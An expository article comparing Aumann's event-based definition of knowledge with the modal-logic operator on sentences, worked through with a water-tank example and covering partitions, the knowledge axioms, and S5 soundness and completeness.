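# Knowledge as a function on events and knowledge as a modal operator: Aumann's definition and the logician's compared

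## What picture of knowledge do the two definitions share?

Epistemic logic is the mathematical study of what agents know about the world and about one another. An agent can be anything that holds information, such as a person, a firm or a processor in a computer network. Philosophers and computer scientists call the subject epistemic logic, while game theorists call much the same work interactive epistemology. Most economists define knowledge as a function on events, where an event is a set of possible states of the world. The function takes the event that it is raining and returns the event that Ann knows it is raining. Logicians define knowledge as an operator on sentences, a symbol placed in front of one sentence to make a longer one.

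Both definitions assume that an agent's information rules out some of the ways the world might be, and that the agent knows whatever is true in all the ways left open. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *A Model for Knowledge*, illustrate this with someone who is walking through San Francisco on a sunny day and has no news of London. San Francisco is sunny in every possibility left open, while London is sunny in some and rainy in others, so the walker knows the weather in San Francisco but not in London. A reliable report of sun in London would rule out the rainy possibilities, so the walker would know more.

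### States and events

A state is one way things might be, described completely enough for the problem at hand. Logicians often say "possible world" instead, and in models with time the word is "point". For example, suppose the level of a water tank is a whole number from 0 (empty) to 5 (full). If only the level matters, and not, say, the tank's colour, there are six states, which form the set S = {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5}.

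Ann and Bob each read the tank's level through their own coarse gauge. The level determines what each gauge shows, so a state only has to specify the level. If Bob's gauge might be broken, "level 3, gauge working" and "level 3, gauge broken" would have to be different states. Pacuit and Parikh (2007), in *Introduction to Formal Epistemology*, use a separate term, "state of nature", for the physical facts that do not depend on anyone's uncertainty. In the tank example, states and states of nature coincide, which is one reason the example is easy.

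An event is a set of states, and it holds at each state in the set. The usage comes from probability theory, where "the die shows an even number" is the set {2, 4, 6}. Let A be the event that the tank is not full, so A = {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}. A holds at level 3 but not at level 5. The six states give 2⁶ = 64 events, including the empty set, which holds at no level, and S, which holds at every level.

Logical words then correspond to operations on sets. For example, "and" corresponds to intersection, because a state belongs to A ∩ B exactly when it belongs to both A and B. In the table, A is still "the tank is not full", and B is "the tank is not empty", {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}.

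| Logical word | Set operation | In the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | intersection, A ∩ B | {1, 2, 3, 4}, "the tank is partly filled" |
| A or B | union, A ∪ B | S, which holds at every level |
| not A | complement, S − A | {5}, "the tank is full" |
| A entails B | inclusion, A ⊆ B | false here: level 0 is in A and not in B |

Unlike intersection, union and complement, inclusion does not produce a new event. "A ⊆ B" is a claim about two events, and its truth does not vary from state to state. People sometimes confuse it with the event "if A then B", which is (S − A) ∪ B and can hold at some states and fail at others. In the tank, this event is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. A ⊆ B holds exactly when "if A then B" is the whole of S, because the only states missing from (S − A) ∪ B are those in A but not in B.

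An event has no wording of its own, so the three sentences "The tank is not full", "the level is at most 4" and "the level is some number other than 5" all pick out the same event.

### What an agent cannot tell apart

Ann's gauge shows the same reading at level 1 as at level 2, so she cannot tell those two states apart. Fagin and colleagues point out that "cannot tell apart" needs some care. Ann understands that 1 and 2 are different levels, but she lacks the information to determine which is the actual one.

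Write s ∼_i t for "agent i cannot tell state s from state t", and suppose that all of agent i's information at a state comes from a reading. Then s ∼_i t means that the reading at s equals the reading at t. Equality has three familiar properties, and the relation takes them over:

- It is reflexive: s ∼_i s, since every state has the same reading as itself.
- It is symmetric: if s ∼_i t, then t ∼_i s.
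- It is transitive: if s ∼_i t and t ∼_i u, then s ∼_i u.

A relation with all three properties is an equivalence relation. The same holds without gauges. Fagin and colleagues observe that an equivalence relation results whenever an agent's information alone determines which states the agent considers possible.

Some relations fail the test. Suppose Carl has no gauge and judges the level by eye, so he can only distinguish levels that are two or more apart. He can't tell 1 from 2 or 2 from 3, but he can tell 1 from 3, so transitivity fails. The standard model excludes such cases.

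The other way to describe an agent's information is with a partition, which divides the states into cells so that every state lies in exactly one cell. Π_i denotes agent i's partition, and Π_i(s) denotes the cell that contains s. That cell is the set of states agent i considers possible when s is the actual state, and game theorists also call it an information set. Ann's gauge divides the states into {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5}, and Bob's divides them into {0}, {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5}.

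| Actual level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's cell | {0} | {1, 2} | {1, 2} | {3, 4} | {3, 4} | {5} |
| Bob's cell | {0} | {1} | {2, 3} | {2, 3} | {4, 5} | {4, 5} |
| Does A ("not full") hold? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

Ann can tell 2 from 3 and Bob can tell 1 from 2, but neither can make the other's distinction, so neither gauge is better in every case.

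With more than one agent, a model may need to include a state that one of the agents has already ruled out. At level 1, Ann's reading excludes level 3. But she cannot exclude level 2, and at level 2 Bob could not exclude level 3. A description of what Ann knows about Bob's information therefore needs level 3. Fagin and colleagues make the same point with a deal of three cards between two players. A player who knows that a certain deal did not happen may still think that the other player considers it possible.

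### Why partitions and equivalence relations carry the same information

Economists usually start from the partition and logicians from the relation, but either can be converted into the other without losing information.

A partition defines a relation ∼, where s ∼ t means that s and t lie in the same cell. The relation is reflexive because every state lies in some cell. It is symmetric because if s lies in the same cell as t, then t lies in the same cell as s. It is transitive because cells do not overlap. If s shares a cell with t and t shares a cell with u, then s and u both lie in the only cell that contains t.

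An equivalence relation ∼ on S partitions S into the sets [s], where [s] contains every state t with s ∼ t. These sets cover S because reflexivity puts each s in [s]. Any two that share a state are equal. If u is in both [s] and [t], then s ∼ u and t ∼ u, so s ∼ t by symmetry and transitivity. Any v in [t] satisfies t ∼ v, so s ∼ v by transitivity, and v is in [s]. The same argument with s and t exchanged shows that everything in [s] is in [t].

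A partition and its equivalence relation each determine the other. If we start with a partition and relate the states that share a cell, then [s], the set of states related to s, is the cell containing s, so we recover the partition. If we start with an equivalence relation and form the sets [s], two states share a set exactly when they are related, so we recover the relation. Ann's relation consists of ten pairs: each of the six states paired with itself, and (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (4, 3). Her partition has four cells.

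As long as the relation is an equivalence relation, the choice between cells and relations is a matter of taste. Any difference between the economist's definition of knowledge and the logician's must then come from something else.

### What "knows" means in this picture

Agent i knows the event A at state s when Π_i(s) ⊆ A, that is, when A holds at every state in the cell. If the cell lies inside A and A lies inside B, then the cell lies inside B, so an agent who knows A also knows everything that A entails. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. Jaakko Hintikka, the philosopher whose work founded the modern logic of knowledge, already granted in 1962 that a person may know one thing and fail to see that another follows from it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) recounts.

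The safest reading of "agent i knows A" is therefore "A follows from agent i's information". This differs little from ordinary knowledge for a gauge reader with six states to consider, but enormously for a mathematician who knows the axioms of a theory. Since both definitions start from the same cells, the objection applies equally to both.

### Where the two definitions came from

The logical tradition is the older of the two. G. H. von Wright began the formal study of knowledge in 1951, and Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) explained the verb "to know" through the alternatives that an agent's knowledge leaves open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Logic* quote Hintikka's later summary, in which knowledge involves "a dichotomy of the space of all possible scenarios" into those compatible and those incompatible with what one knows.

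That is a two-way split made from one standpoint. A partition into cells also requires the splits made at different states to fit together, and in Hintikka's own theory they did not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hintikka counted a situation in which the agent has learned something more as an alternative to the present one, but not the reverse, because the agent knows less in the present situation. The relation is therefore not symmetric, so the founding text of the logical tradition did not contain the model that logicians and economists now share.

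Partitions came from game theory, where John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used them in 1944 to describe what a player knows at a given move. Their book follows its section on partitions with one titled "Logistic interpretation of sets and partitions". The economist and mathematician Robert Aumann then put partitions to a new use. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) proved that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their final probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those final probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know something, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

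"Agreeing to Disagree" defines knowing in a single line, in the middle of an argument about something else. Person 1 knows an event when the event includes person 1's cell. Aumann did not give the function on events a symbol there. None of the paper's eight references is a work of logic, and his definition apparently owed nothing to Hintikka's.

Computer scientists brought the two lines together. Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, credit John McCarthy with showing in 1978 why common knowledge matters for artificial intelligence, and Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses with doing the same for distributed computing, the study of networks of machines that work together by exchanging messages. Engineers in that field already talked about knowledge informally, saying for example that a sender knows a packet has arrived once it has the acknowledgement, and can then send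 the next one. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, first presented in 1984, set out to make such talk exact, and cited Hintikka and Aumann in the same sentence as earlier students of the concept. The shared picture suits machines well because "cannot tell apart" has a plain meaning for them. A processor cannot tell two situations apart when its internal state is the same in both.

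Since then authors have been free to use either definition, and some explain their choice. Gonczarowski and Moses (2013), in *Timely Common Knowledge*, write that there are "two equivalent ways of defining knowledge", one with modal operators on propositions and one with functions on events. They use the second because it makes fixed points easier to formulate. A fixed point of a function is something the function leaves unchanged, and common knowledge can be defined as one. It is not obvious how one of two equivalent definitions could make anything easier, so if the second does, "equivalent" must leave out some difference between them. Are these two definitions or one, and what difference does the choice make?

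## How does Aumann define knowledge as a function on events?

At any given state, an agent either knows an event or does not. Aumann's definition collects all the states at which agent i knows A and treats the collection as an event in its own right:

K_i(A) = {s ∈ S : Π_i(s) ⊆ A}

K_i(A) contains exactly the states whose cell lies inside A. K_i is therefore a function from events to events, and its definition needs only a set of states and a partition for each agent. *A Model for Knowledge* uses the term "Aumann structure" for a model with these components and no sentences.

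A quicker way to find K_i(A) is to take the union of all of i's cells that lie inside A, leaving out any cell with even one state outside A. This gives the same set as checking, for each state s, whether Π_i(s) lies inside A. If Π_i(s) lies inside A, then s belongs to a cell inside A. Conversely, if s belongs to some cell C inside A, then Π_i(s) = C because cells do not overlap, so Π_i(s) lies inside A.

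### Ann, Bob and the tank that is not full

Let A again be the event that the tank is not full, {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}. Ann's cells {0}, {1, 2} and {3, 4} fit inside A, and {5} does not, so

K_Ann(A) = {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}.

This is A itself. Whenever the tank is not full, Ann knows that it is not full. Bob's cells {0}, {1} and {2, 3} also fit inside A, but {4, 5} sticks out, so

K_Bob(A) = {0, 1, 2, 3}.

At level 4 the tank is not full, but Bob does not know this, because his gauge shows the same reading at level 5.

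"Bob knows that the tank is not full" is now a set of levels, so Ann's function can take it as an input. Her cells {0} and {1, 2} fit inside {0, 1, 2, 3}, while {3, 4} does not:

K_Ann(K_Bob(A)) = {0, 1, 2}.

This is the event that Ann knows that Bob knows that the tank is not full. It excludes level 3, where Bob knows the tank is not full but Ann cannot rule out level 4, where he would not know. The order of the names matters, because K_Bob(K_Ann(A)) equals K_Bob(A), which is {0, 1, 2, 3}, so at level 3 Bob knows that Ann knows.

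The output of K_i is always another event, so nested knowledge needs no separate definition, and the ordinary set operations apply to the output. For example, Ann does not know whether Bob knows A if she knows neither K_Bob(A) nor its complement, {4, 5}. She knows K_Bob(A) at levels 0, 1 and 2, and she knows {4, 5} only at level 5. So {3, 4} is the event that Ann does not know whether Bob knows that the tank is not full.

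An event is just a set of states, however it is described. "The level is at most 3" and "Bob knows A" both describe the set {0, 1, 2, 3}, so Ann knows one in exactly the states where she knows the other.

### Five descriptions of the same information

Aumann (1999), in *Interactive epistemology I*, treated this definition at length and gave five interchangeable starting points for describing what an agent knows.

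A signal function assigns to each state the signal that the agent observes there. Ann's signal is her gauge reading, say "empty" at 0, "low" at 1 and 2, "high" at 3 and 4, and "full" at 5. The signal need not come from an actual gauge. Samet (2009), in *S5 knowledge without partitions*, describes it as a metaphor for whatever the agent learns.

An information function I assigns to each state s the set of states that have the same signal as s. This set, I(s), is the same as the cell Π_i(s). A function I from states to events is an information function only if each s belongs to I(s) and any two values of I are either equal or disjoint.

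The partition is the collection of all the values of I, and the operator K comes from the partition by the definition above.

The last starting point is the family of events that the agent knows whenever they hold, which are the events with K(A) = A. Game theorists call such events self-evident. Since K(A) is the union of the cells inside A, an event is self-evident exactly when it is a union of cells. Ann has four cells, so 2⁴ = 16 of the 64 events are self-evident to her. The event {1, 2} is one of them, but {4} is not, because at level 4 she cannot rule out level 3. The complement of a union of cells is the union of the remaining cells, and any union of such unions is also a union of cells, so the family is closed under complement and arbitrary union. Any family of events with these two properties can serve as a starting point.

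| Starting point | Ann's version |
|---|---|
| Signal function | "empty" at 0, "low" at 1 and 2, "high" at 3 and 4, "full" at 5 |
| Information function | I(0) = {0}, I(1) = I(2) = {1, 2}, I(3) = I(4) = {3, 4}, I(5) = {5} |
| Partition | {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5} |
| Operator | 64 values, such as K({0, 1, 2, 3}) = {0, 1, 2} |
| Self-evident events | the 16 unions of Ann's cells |

The cell containing s is the intersection of all members of the family that contain s. The family is closed under complement and union, and therefore under intersection, so the cell is itself a member and is the smallest one containing s. For Ann at level 1, the cell is {1, 2}.

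These smallest members form a partition. Suppose M, the smallest member containing s, overlaps N, the smallest member containing t. The overlap and the rest of M both belong to the family, and s lies in one of them. If s were in the rest of M, that would be a smaller member containing s, which is impossible. So s lies in the overlap, and since M is the smallest member containing s, the overlap must be all of M. M is therefore inside N. By the same argument N is inside M, so they are equal.

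If each state is then assigned the cell that contains it as its signal, the result is again a signal function, though it may not be the original one. A partition determines a signal function only up to a renaming of the signals. If Ann's gauge showed colours instead of words, then of the five descriptions, only her signal function would change.

### Three axioms for the operator

The operator is the least obvious place to start, because most functions on events have nothing to do with knowledge. There are 64⁶⁴ functions from the tank's 64 events to themselves, but only 203 of them describe knowledge, one for each way to partition the six levels. Aumann uses three axioms to pick out these functions. With only one agent, we can omit the operator's subscript.

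- **Truth:** K(A) ⊆ A. An agent knows only what is true.
- **Monotonicity:** if A ⊆ B, then K(A) ⊆ K(B). An agent who knows A knows whatever A entails.
- **Negative introspection:** S − K(A) ⊆ K(S − K(A)). An agent who does not know A knows that they do not know it.

Monotonicity is logical omniscience stated as an axiom, so anyone who objects to logical omniscience can now identify the assumption responsible.

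Every operator that comes from a partition satisfies all three axioms. Truth holds because each state belongs to its own cell. Monotonicity holds because a cell inside A is also inside any event that contains A. For negative introspection, suppose that s is not in K(A), so its cell is not inside A. Every state in that cell has the same cell, so none of them is in K(A). The whole cell therefore lies inside S − K(A), so s is in K(S − K(A)). For example, Bob at level 4 does not know that the tank is not full. He would not know it at level 5 either, so he knows that he does not know it.

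*Knowing that you do not know everything* (2026) shows that part of negative introspection follows from the other two axioms. Truth gives S − A ⊆ S − K(A), and monotonicity then gives K(S − A) ⊆ K(S − K(A)), so an agent who knows that A is false also knows that they do not know A. The full axiom is needed for agents who are undecided about A, like Bob at level 4.

### What follows from the axioms

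An agent who knows something also knows that they know it. This property, called positive introspection, is K(A) ⊆ K(K(A)). Many lists of axioms include it, but Aumann can derive it:

1. Let N = S − K(A), the event that the agent does not know A.
2. Negative introspection gives N ⊆ K(N), and truth gives K(N) ⊆ N, so K(N) = N.
3. Therefore S − K(N) = S − N = K(A).
4. Negative introspection applied to N gives S − K(N) ⊆ K(S − K(N)). By step 3, this is K(A) ⊆ K(K(A)).

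Together with truth, positive introspection gives K(K(A)) = K(A), so K(A) is always self-evident.

The agent also always knows S, the event that holds at every state. By truth, K(∅) ⊆ ∅, so K(∅) = ∅. Negative introspection applied to ∅ then gives S ⊆ K(S), so K(S) = S.

*Knowing that you do not know everything* notes that truth and monotonicity alone do not imply K(S) = S. The function that sends every event to ∅ satisfies both, but it makes K(S) empty. Monotonicity gives K(A) ⊆ K(S) for every event A, so an agent at a state outside K(S) knows nothing. Negative introspection rules out such states, because an agent who does not know A must know that they do not know A.

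The axioms also let a family of events represent the operator. Fukuda (2019), in *Epistemic foundations for set-algebraic representations of knowledge*, worked out which properties this requires. Truth, monotonicity and positive introspection are sufficient for K(A) to be the largest self-evident event inside A. K(A) is self-evident by positive introspection and lies inside A by truth. If B is any self-evident event inside A, then B = K(B) ⊆ K(A) by monotonicity.

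Closure under complement also requires negative introspection. Suppose A is self-evident, so A = K(A). Then S − A = S − K(A) ⊆ K(S − K(A)) = K(S − A). Truth gives the reverse inclusion, K(S − A) ⊆ S − A, so S − A is also self-evident. Without negative introspection, an agent who knows A whenever it holds might not know when it does not hold.

### From the operator back to the partition

Suppose K gives a value for every subset of S and satisfies the three axioms. Then exactly one partition produces K, and the cell that contains s is

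I(s) = S − K(S − {s}).

In this formula, S − {s} is the event that the actual state is not s. K(S − {s}) is the event that the agent has ruled s out. Its complement, I(s), therefore contains every state at which the agent considers s possible.

To find Ann's cell at level 3, we apply K_Ann to S − {3} = {0, 1, 2, 4, 5}. The result is {0, 1, 2, 5}, which omits level 4 because Ann cannot rule out level 3 when the level is 4. The complement of this result is {3, 4}, which is Ann's cell at level 3.

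The proof has to show that the sets I(s) form a partition whose operator is K, and then that no other partition would do.

1. **Every state s is in I(s).** By truth, K(S − {s}) is inside S − {s}, so it does not contain s. Its complement does.

2. **Every I(s) is self-evident.** I(s) has the form S − K(A), with A = S − {s}. Negative introspection and truth make every event of that form self-evident.

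3. **If t is in I(s), then I(t) is inside I(s).** Since t is in I(s), it is not in K(S − {s}), so K(S − {s}) ⊆ S − {t}. Apply K to both sides. The left side does not change, by positive introspection and truth, so K(S − {s}) ⊆ K(S − {t}). Taking complements reverses the inclusion and gives I(t) ⊆ I(s).

4. **If t is in I(s), then s is in I(t).** Suppose s is not in I(t). Then I(t) ⊆ S − {s}. By step 2 and monotonicity, I(t) = K(I(t)) ⊆ K(S − {s}) = S − I(s). But t is in I(t), by step 1, so t is not in I(s), which contradicts the starting point.

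5. **The sets I(s) form a partition.** They cover S by step 1. If t is in I(s), then step 3 gives I(t) ⊆ I(s), and step 4 allows the same argument with s and t exchanged, so I(t) = I(s). If some state u lies in both I(s) and I(t), then I(s) = I(u) = I(t). Sets that overlap are therefore equal.

6. **The operator of this partition is K.** If I(s) ⊆ A, then s is in I(s) = K(I(s)) ⊆ K(A). For the other direction, suppose s is in K(A), and let t be any state outside A. Then A ⊆ S − {t}, so s is in K(S − {t}) by monotonicity. This means that s is not in I(t), and by step 4 t is not in I(s). No state outside A is in I(s), so I(s) ⊆ A.

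7. **No other partition produces K.** Suppose a partition Π produces K. The cells of Π inside S − {s} are all the cells except Π(s), so K(S − {s}) = S − Π(s). Taking complements, Π(s) = I(s).

Therefore, 203 of the 64⁶⁴ functions on the tank's events satisfy the axioms, one for each partition. The formula for I(s) also shows that, under the axioms, six of Ann's 64 values of K determine the other 58. Someone who knew only her values for S − {0}, S − {1} and so on could work out her partition, and from it the rest.

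The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) instead recovers the cell at s as the intersection of all the events that the agent knows at s. This gives the same cell, I(s), because by step 6 those events are exactly the ones that include I(s), and I(s) is one of them.

The economist John Geanakoplos wrote in 1994 that the partition approach was "completely equivalent" to the operator approach. Samet quotes this remark and qualifies it. The proof above requires K to be defined at S − {s}, and Samet constructs operators on smaller collections of events that satisfy the axioms but do not come from any partition.

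### Knowing each and knowing all

For an operator that comes from a partition, knowing several events together is the same as knowing each of them. Take any collection of events A_j, finite or infinite. The following statements are equivalent:

- s is in K(⋂ A_j).
- Π(s) ⊆ ⋂ A_j.
- Π(s) ⊆ A_j for every j.
- s is in K(A_j) for every j.
- s is in ⋂ K(A_j).

So K(⋂ A_j) = ⋂ K(A_j). The infinite case matters because common knowledge is an intersection of infinitely many events. As a finite example, let B be the event that the tank is not empty. Bob knows A at {0, 1, 2, 3} and B at {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. He knows both at {1, 2, 3}, which is also where he knows A ∩ B, the event that the tank is partly filled.

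K does not always preserve unions. K_Ann({1}) and K_Ann({2}) are both empty, because Ann can't tell levels 1 and 2 apart, but K_Ann({1, 2}) = {1, 2}. At either level, she knows that the level is 1 or 2 but not which. Monotonicity implies only that K(A) ∪ K(B) ⊆ K(A ∪ B).

The rule for intersections explains why different authors can list different axioms for the same operator. Samet assumes truth, negative introspection and the rule for two events, K(A) ∩ K(B) = K(A ∩ B). Monotonicity then follows, because if A ⊆ B, then A = A ∩ B, so K(A) = K(A) ∩ K(B) ⊆ K(B). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assumes the rule for arbitrary intersections and adds positive introspection and K(S) = S. For operators on all subsets of S, these lists are equivalent to Aumann's three axioms. Each list implies his axioms, which imply a partition, and all the other properties follow from the partition.

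Baston (2024), in *Agent-Based Logics in Dependent Type Theory*, uses another list of axioms in a computer-checked proof, written in the language Agda, that knowledge operators and equivalence relations determine each other. In place of monotonicity, Baston assumes that if a collection of events jointly entails B, then an agent who knows every event in the collection knows B. Monotonicity is the case with one event in the collection, and K(S) = S is the case with none. Every operator that satisfies Aumann's axioms on all subsets of S also meets Baston's condition, even for infinite collections, because if ⋂ A_j ⊆ B, then ⋂ K(A_j) = K(⋂ A_j) ⊆ K(B).

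## How does modal logic define knowledge as an operator on sentences?

The logician's k_i takes a sentence and returns a longer sentence, whereas Aumann's K_i maps sets to sets. The logician's definition therefore needs a language and a rule for when its sentences are true.

### The language

The smallest units are basic sentences, which the logic does not analyse further. For the tank one is enough: let p stand for "the tank is not full". Four rules then produce all the formulas:

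- Every basic sentence is a formula.
- If φ is a formula, so is ¬φ, "not φ".
- If φ and ψ are formulas, so is (φ ∧ ψ), "φ and ψ".
- If φ is a formula and i is an agent, then k_i φ is a formula, "agent i knows φ".

Other connectives are abbreviations. φ ∨ ψ ("φ or ψ") is short for ¬(¬φ ∧ ¬ψ), and φ → ψ ("if φ then ψ") is short for ¬φ ∨ ψ. The formula ¬k_i ¬φ means that agent i considers φ possible. "Ann does not know whether Bob knows that the tank is not full" becomes ¬k_Ann k_Bob p ∧ ¬k_Ann ¬k_Bob p.

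Every formula comes from finitely many uses of these rules, so it has a finite length. No formula can therefore use "and" to join infinitely many others, such as k_Ann p, k_Ann k_Bob p, k_Ann k_Bob k_Ann p and so on. This is why common knowledge needs its own symbol.

### When a formula is true

A Kripke structure M consists of a set S of states, a relation ∼_i for each agent i, and a rule π that makes each basic sentence true or false at each state. In the tank example, S and the two relations are the same as before, and π makes p true at levels 0 to 4 and false at level 5.

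Write (M, s) ⊨ φ for "φ is true at state s of M". There is one clause for each way of forming a formula:

- (M, s) ⊨ p exactly when π makes p true at s.
- (M, s) ⊨ ¬φ exactly when φ is not true at s.
- (M, s) ⊨ φ ∧ ψ exactly when φ and ψ are both true at s.
- (M, s) ⊨ k_i φ exactly when (M, t) ⊨ φ for every state t with s ∼_i t.

The clauses determine the truth of a long formula from the truth of its parts. For example, k_Ann k_Bob p is true at level 2 if k_Bob p is true at levels 1 and 2, which Ann cannot tell apart. At level 1 Bob considers only level 1 possible, and p is true there. At level 2 he considers levels 2 and 3 possible, and p is true at both. So k_Ann k_Bob p is true at level 2.

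At level 3, Ann considers levels 3 and 4 possible. At level 4, Bob considers level 5 possible, and p is false at level 5, so k_Bob p is false at level 4. Ann considers level 4 possible at level 3, so k_Ann k_Bob p is false there.

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | true | true | true | true | true | false |
| k_Bob p | true | true | true | true | false | false |
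| k_Ann k_Bob p | true | true | true | false | false | false |

The only basic sentence, p, has the same truth value at levels 2 and 3, but k_Ann k_Bob p does not. *A Model for Knowledge* points out that the basic sentences true at a state do not determine the truth of every other sentence there, because the relations matter too.

The formula k_Ann p is true at levels 0 to 4, exactly where p is true. K_Ann(A) was A itself, but k_Ann p is a different formula from p, because an operator on sentences always adds a symbol to the sentence it is applied to.

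### Truth at a state and validity

The formula k_Ann k_Bob p is true at some levels of the tank and false at others, but p → k_Ann p is true at every level, so logicians call it valid in the structure. Its validity depends on Ann's gauge, because the formula would be false at level 4 if she had Bob's.

The formula k_Ann p → p is true at every state of every structure whose relations are equivalence relations, so it is valid in that class of structures and does not depend on any gauge. General principles of knowledge are formulas valid in a class of structures.

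A formula is satisfiable in a class of structures if it is true at some state of some structure in the class. Since φ is valid exactly when ¬φ is not satisfiable, any test for satisfiability can also be used to test for validity.

### The axioms and rules of S5

An axiom system produces formulas from other formulas without mentioning states at all. In S5, every formula of one of the following forms is an axiom:

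- **Tautologies:** formulas that are true because of "not" and "and" alone, such as k_Ann p ∨ ¬k_Ann p.
- **Distribution:** (k_i φ ∧ k_i(φ → ψ)) → k_i ψ.
- **Truth:** k_i φ → φ.
- **Positive introspection:** k_i φ → k_i k_i φ.
- **Negative introspection:** ¬k_i φ → k_i ¬k_i φ.

There are two rules of inference. Modus ponens lets us infer ψ from φ and φ → ψ. Knowledge generalization lets us infer k_i φ from φ, provided φ is a theorem. A proof is a finite list of formulas in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and a theorem is the last formula of a proof.

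Aumann assumed monotonicity, which is not on the list but follows from it. If φ → ψ is a theorem, so is k_i(φ → ψ) by generalization, and distribution then gives k_i φ → k_i ψ.

Positive introspection is redundant here, just as it was for events. *Completeness and Complexity*, the next chapter of the textbook that contains *A Model for Knowledge*, leaves the proof as an exercise. With the agent's subscript omitted, and the steps that need only "not" and "and" compressed, it runs:

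1. k¬kφ → ¬kφ (truth)
2. kφ → ¬k¬kφ (from 1)
3. ¬k¬kφ → k¬k¬kφ (negative introspection)
4. ¬kφ → k¬kφ (negative introspection)
5. ¬k¬kφ → kφ (from 4)
6. k(¬k¬kφ → kφ) (from 5, by generalization)
7. k¬k¬kφ → kkφ (from 6, by distribution)
8. kφ → kkφ (from 2, 3 and 7)

The corresponding proof for events was shorter because "the agent does not know that they do not know A" and "the agent knows A" are the same set, so K gives the same result for both. Here ¬k¬kφ and kφ are different formulas, so the proof needs lines 5 to 7 to replace one with the other after a k.

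### Why generalization applies only to theorems

If we could apply generalization to an assumption, we could assume p, infer k_Bob p, and conclude p → k_Bob p. This formula means that if the tank is not full, Bob knows it, which is false at level 4.

Modus ponens preserves truth at a single state. If φ and φ → ψ are both true at level 4, so is ψ. Generalization preserves only validity. If φ is true at every state of a structure, then it is true at every state that agent i considers possible, whatever the actual state is, so k_i φ is also true at every state. But φ being true at level 4 does not imply that k_i φ is true there.

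In propositional logic, which has "not" and "and" but no knowledge operators, a proof of ψ from the assumption φ guarantees a proof of φ → ψ. *Completeness and Complexity* shows that this guarantee fails once a proof may apply generalization to its assumptions. An equivalent system avoids the problem by dropping the generalization rule and adding as axioms every old axiom with any string of knowledge operators in front of it.

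### Soundness

A system is sound for a class of structures if all its theorems are valid in the class. For S5 and equivalence relations, we only need to check that the axioms are valid, since both rules preserve validity.

Tautologies and distribution are valid for any relations. If φ and φ → ψ are true at every state the agent considers possible, then so is ψ. Truth and negative introspection hold for the same reasons as they did for partitions. Truth depends on the relation being reflexive, and negative introspection depends on it being symmetric and transitive. Positive introspection needs only transitivity. If s ∼ t and t ∼ u, then s ∼ u, so an agent who knows φ at s also knows it at t.

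All the theorems of S5 can be valid in a structure even if its relations are not equivalence relations. *Completeness and Complexity* gives an example with one agent and two states, s and t. The sentence p is true at both states, and at both the agent considers only t possible. The relation is not reflexive, because the agent at s does not consider s possible. But exactly the same formulas are true at s as at t, so the lack of reflexivity does not affect which formulas are true.

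If we change π so that p is false at s, then kp is still true there, so the truth axiom fails. The reverse conclusion holds when the axioms are valid under every choice of π. Logicians call a set of states with its relations, but without π, a frame. An Aumann structure is a frame.

### Completeness

A system is complete for a class of structures if every formula that is valid in the class is a theorem. Soundness and completeness together mean that the theorems are exactly the valid formulas. Completeness is much harder to prove, because it requires showing that every valid formula has a formal proof. The standard argument builds a structure out of formulas.

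1. **Restate the goal.** Call a formula consistent if its negation is not a theorem, and a set of formulas consistent if the conjunction of any finite number of its members is consistent. It is enough to show that every consistent formula is true somewhere in a structure with equivalence relations. If a valid φ were not a theorem, ¬φ would be consistent, and therefore true somewhere, and φ would not be valid.

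2. **Enlarge consistent sets.** List all formulas as ψ₁, ψ₂, ψ₃ and so on. Start from any consistent set and go through the list, adding each formula if the set stays consistent. The result is a maximal consistent set, which contains exactly one of ψ and ¬ψ for every formula ψ.

3. **Use these sets as states.** Let each maximal consistent set V be a state, and make a basic sentence true at V exactly when it belongs to V. Let agent i consider W possible at V when W contains every φ for which k_i φ is in V.

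4. **Show that truth is membership.** The claim is that any formula is true at V exactly when it belongs to V. The proof goes from shorter formulas to longer ones, and the hard case is k_i ψ. If k_i ψ is in V, then ψ is in every W that agent i considers possible, so k_i ψ is true at V. If k_i ψ is not in V, we need a possible W that contains ¬ψ. Take all the φ for which k_i φ is in V, and add ¬ψ. If this set were inconsistent, finitely many of those φ would together imply ψ. Generalization and distribution would then put k_i ψ in V, which is a contradiction. So the set is consistent, and step 2 enlarges it to the required W.

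5. **Check the relations.** The truth axiom makes each relation reflexive. Negative introspection ensures that if agent i considers both W and X possible at V, then agent i considers X possible at W. To see this, suppose that k_i φ is in W but φ is not in X. Then k_i φ is not in V, so V contains ¬k_i φ, and therefore k_i ¬k_i φ. That puts ¬k_i φ in W, next to k_i φ, and W would be inconsistent. A reflexive relation with this further property is an equivalence relation.

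Every consistent formula belongs to some maximal consistent set, and by step 4 it is true at that state. This completes the proof. Aumann used much the same construction to explain what a state is.

Computers have checked completeness proofs of this kind. *Formalization of PAL·S5 in Proof Assistant* (2020) proves completeness for S5 with several agents. *Stalnaker's Epistemic Logic in Isabelle/HOL* (2024) reuses the general strategy from an earlier formalization to prove completeness for S4.2, a weaker logic of knowledge.

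### What the language adds

The event {0, 1, 2, 3} belongs to one tank with six levels, but the formula k_Bob p has a truth value in any structure that has a Bob and gives p a truth value, including that tank and one with a hundred levels. We can therefore compare situations by checking whether the same formula is true in each.

Economists can also state general principles, such as K_i(A) ⊆ A for every event A in every Aumann structure, but they do so in ordinary mathematics about the structures. The logician's principle k_i φ → φ is a pattern of formulas within a precisely defined language, so logicians can ask which formulas are valid and whether a short list of axioms yields all of them. The completeness theorem for S5 shows that the S5 axioms do.

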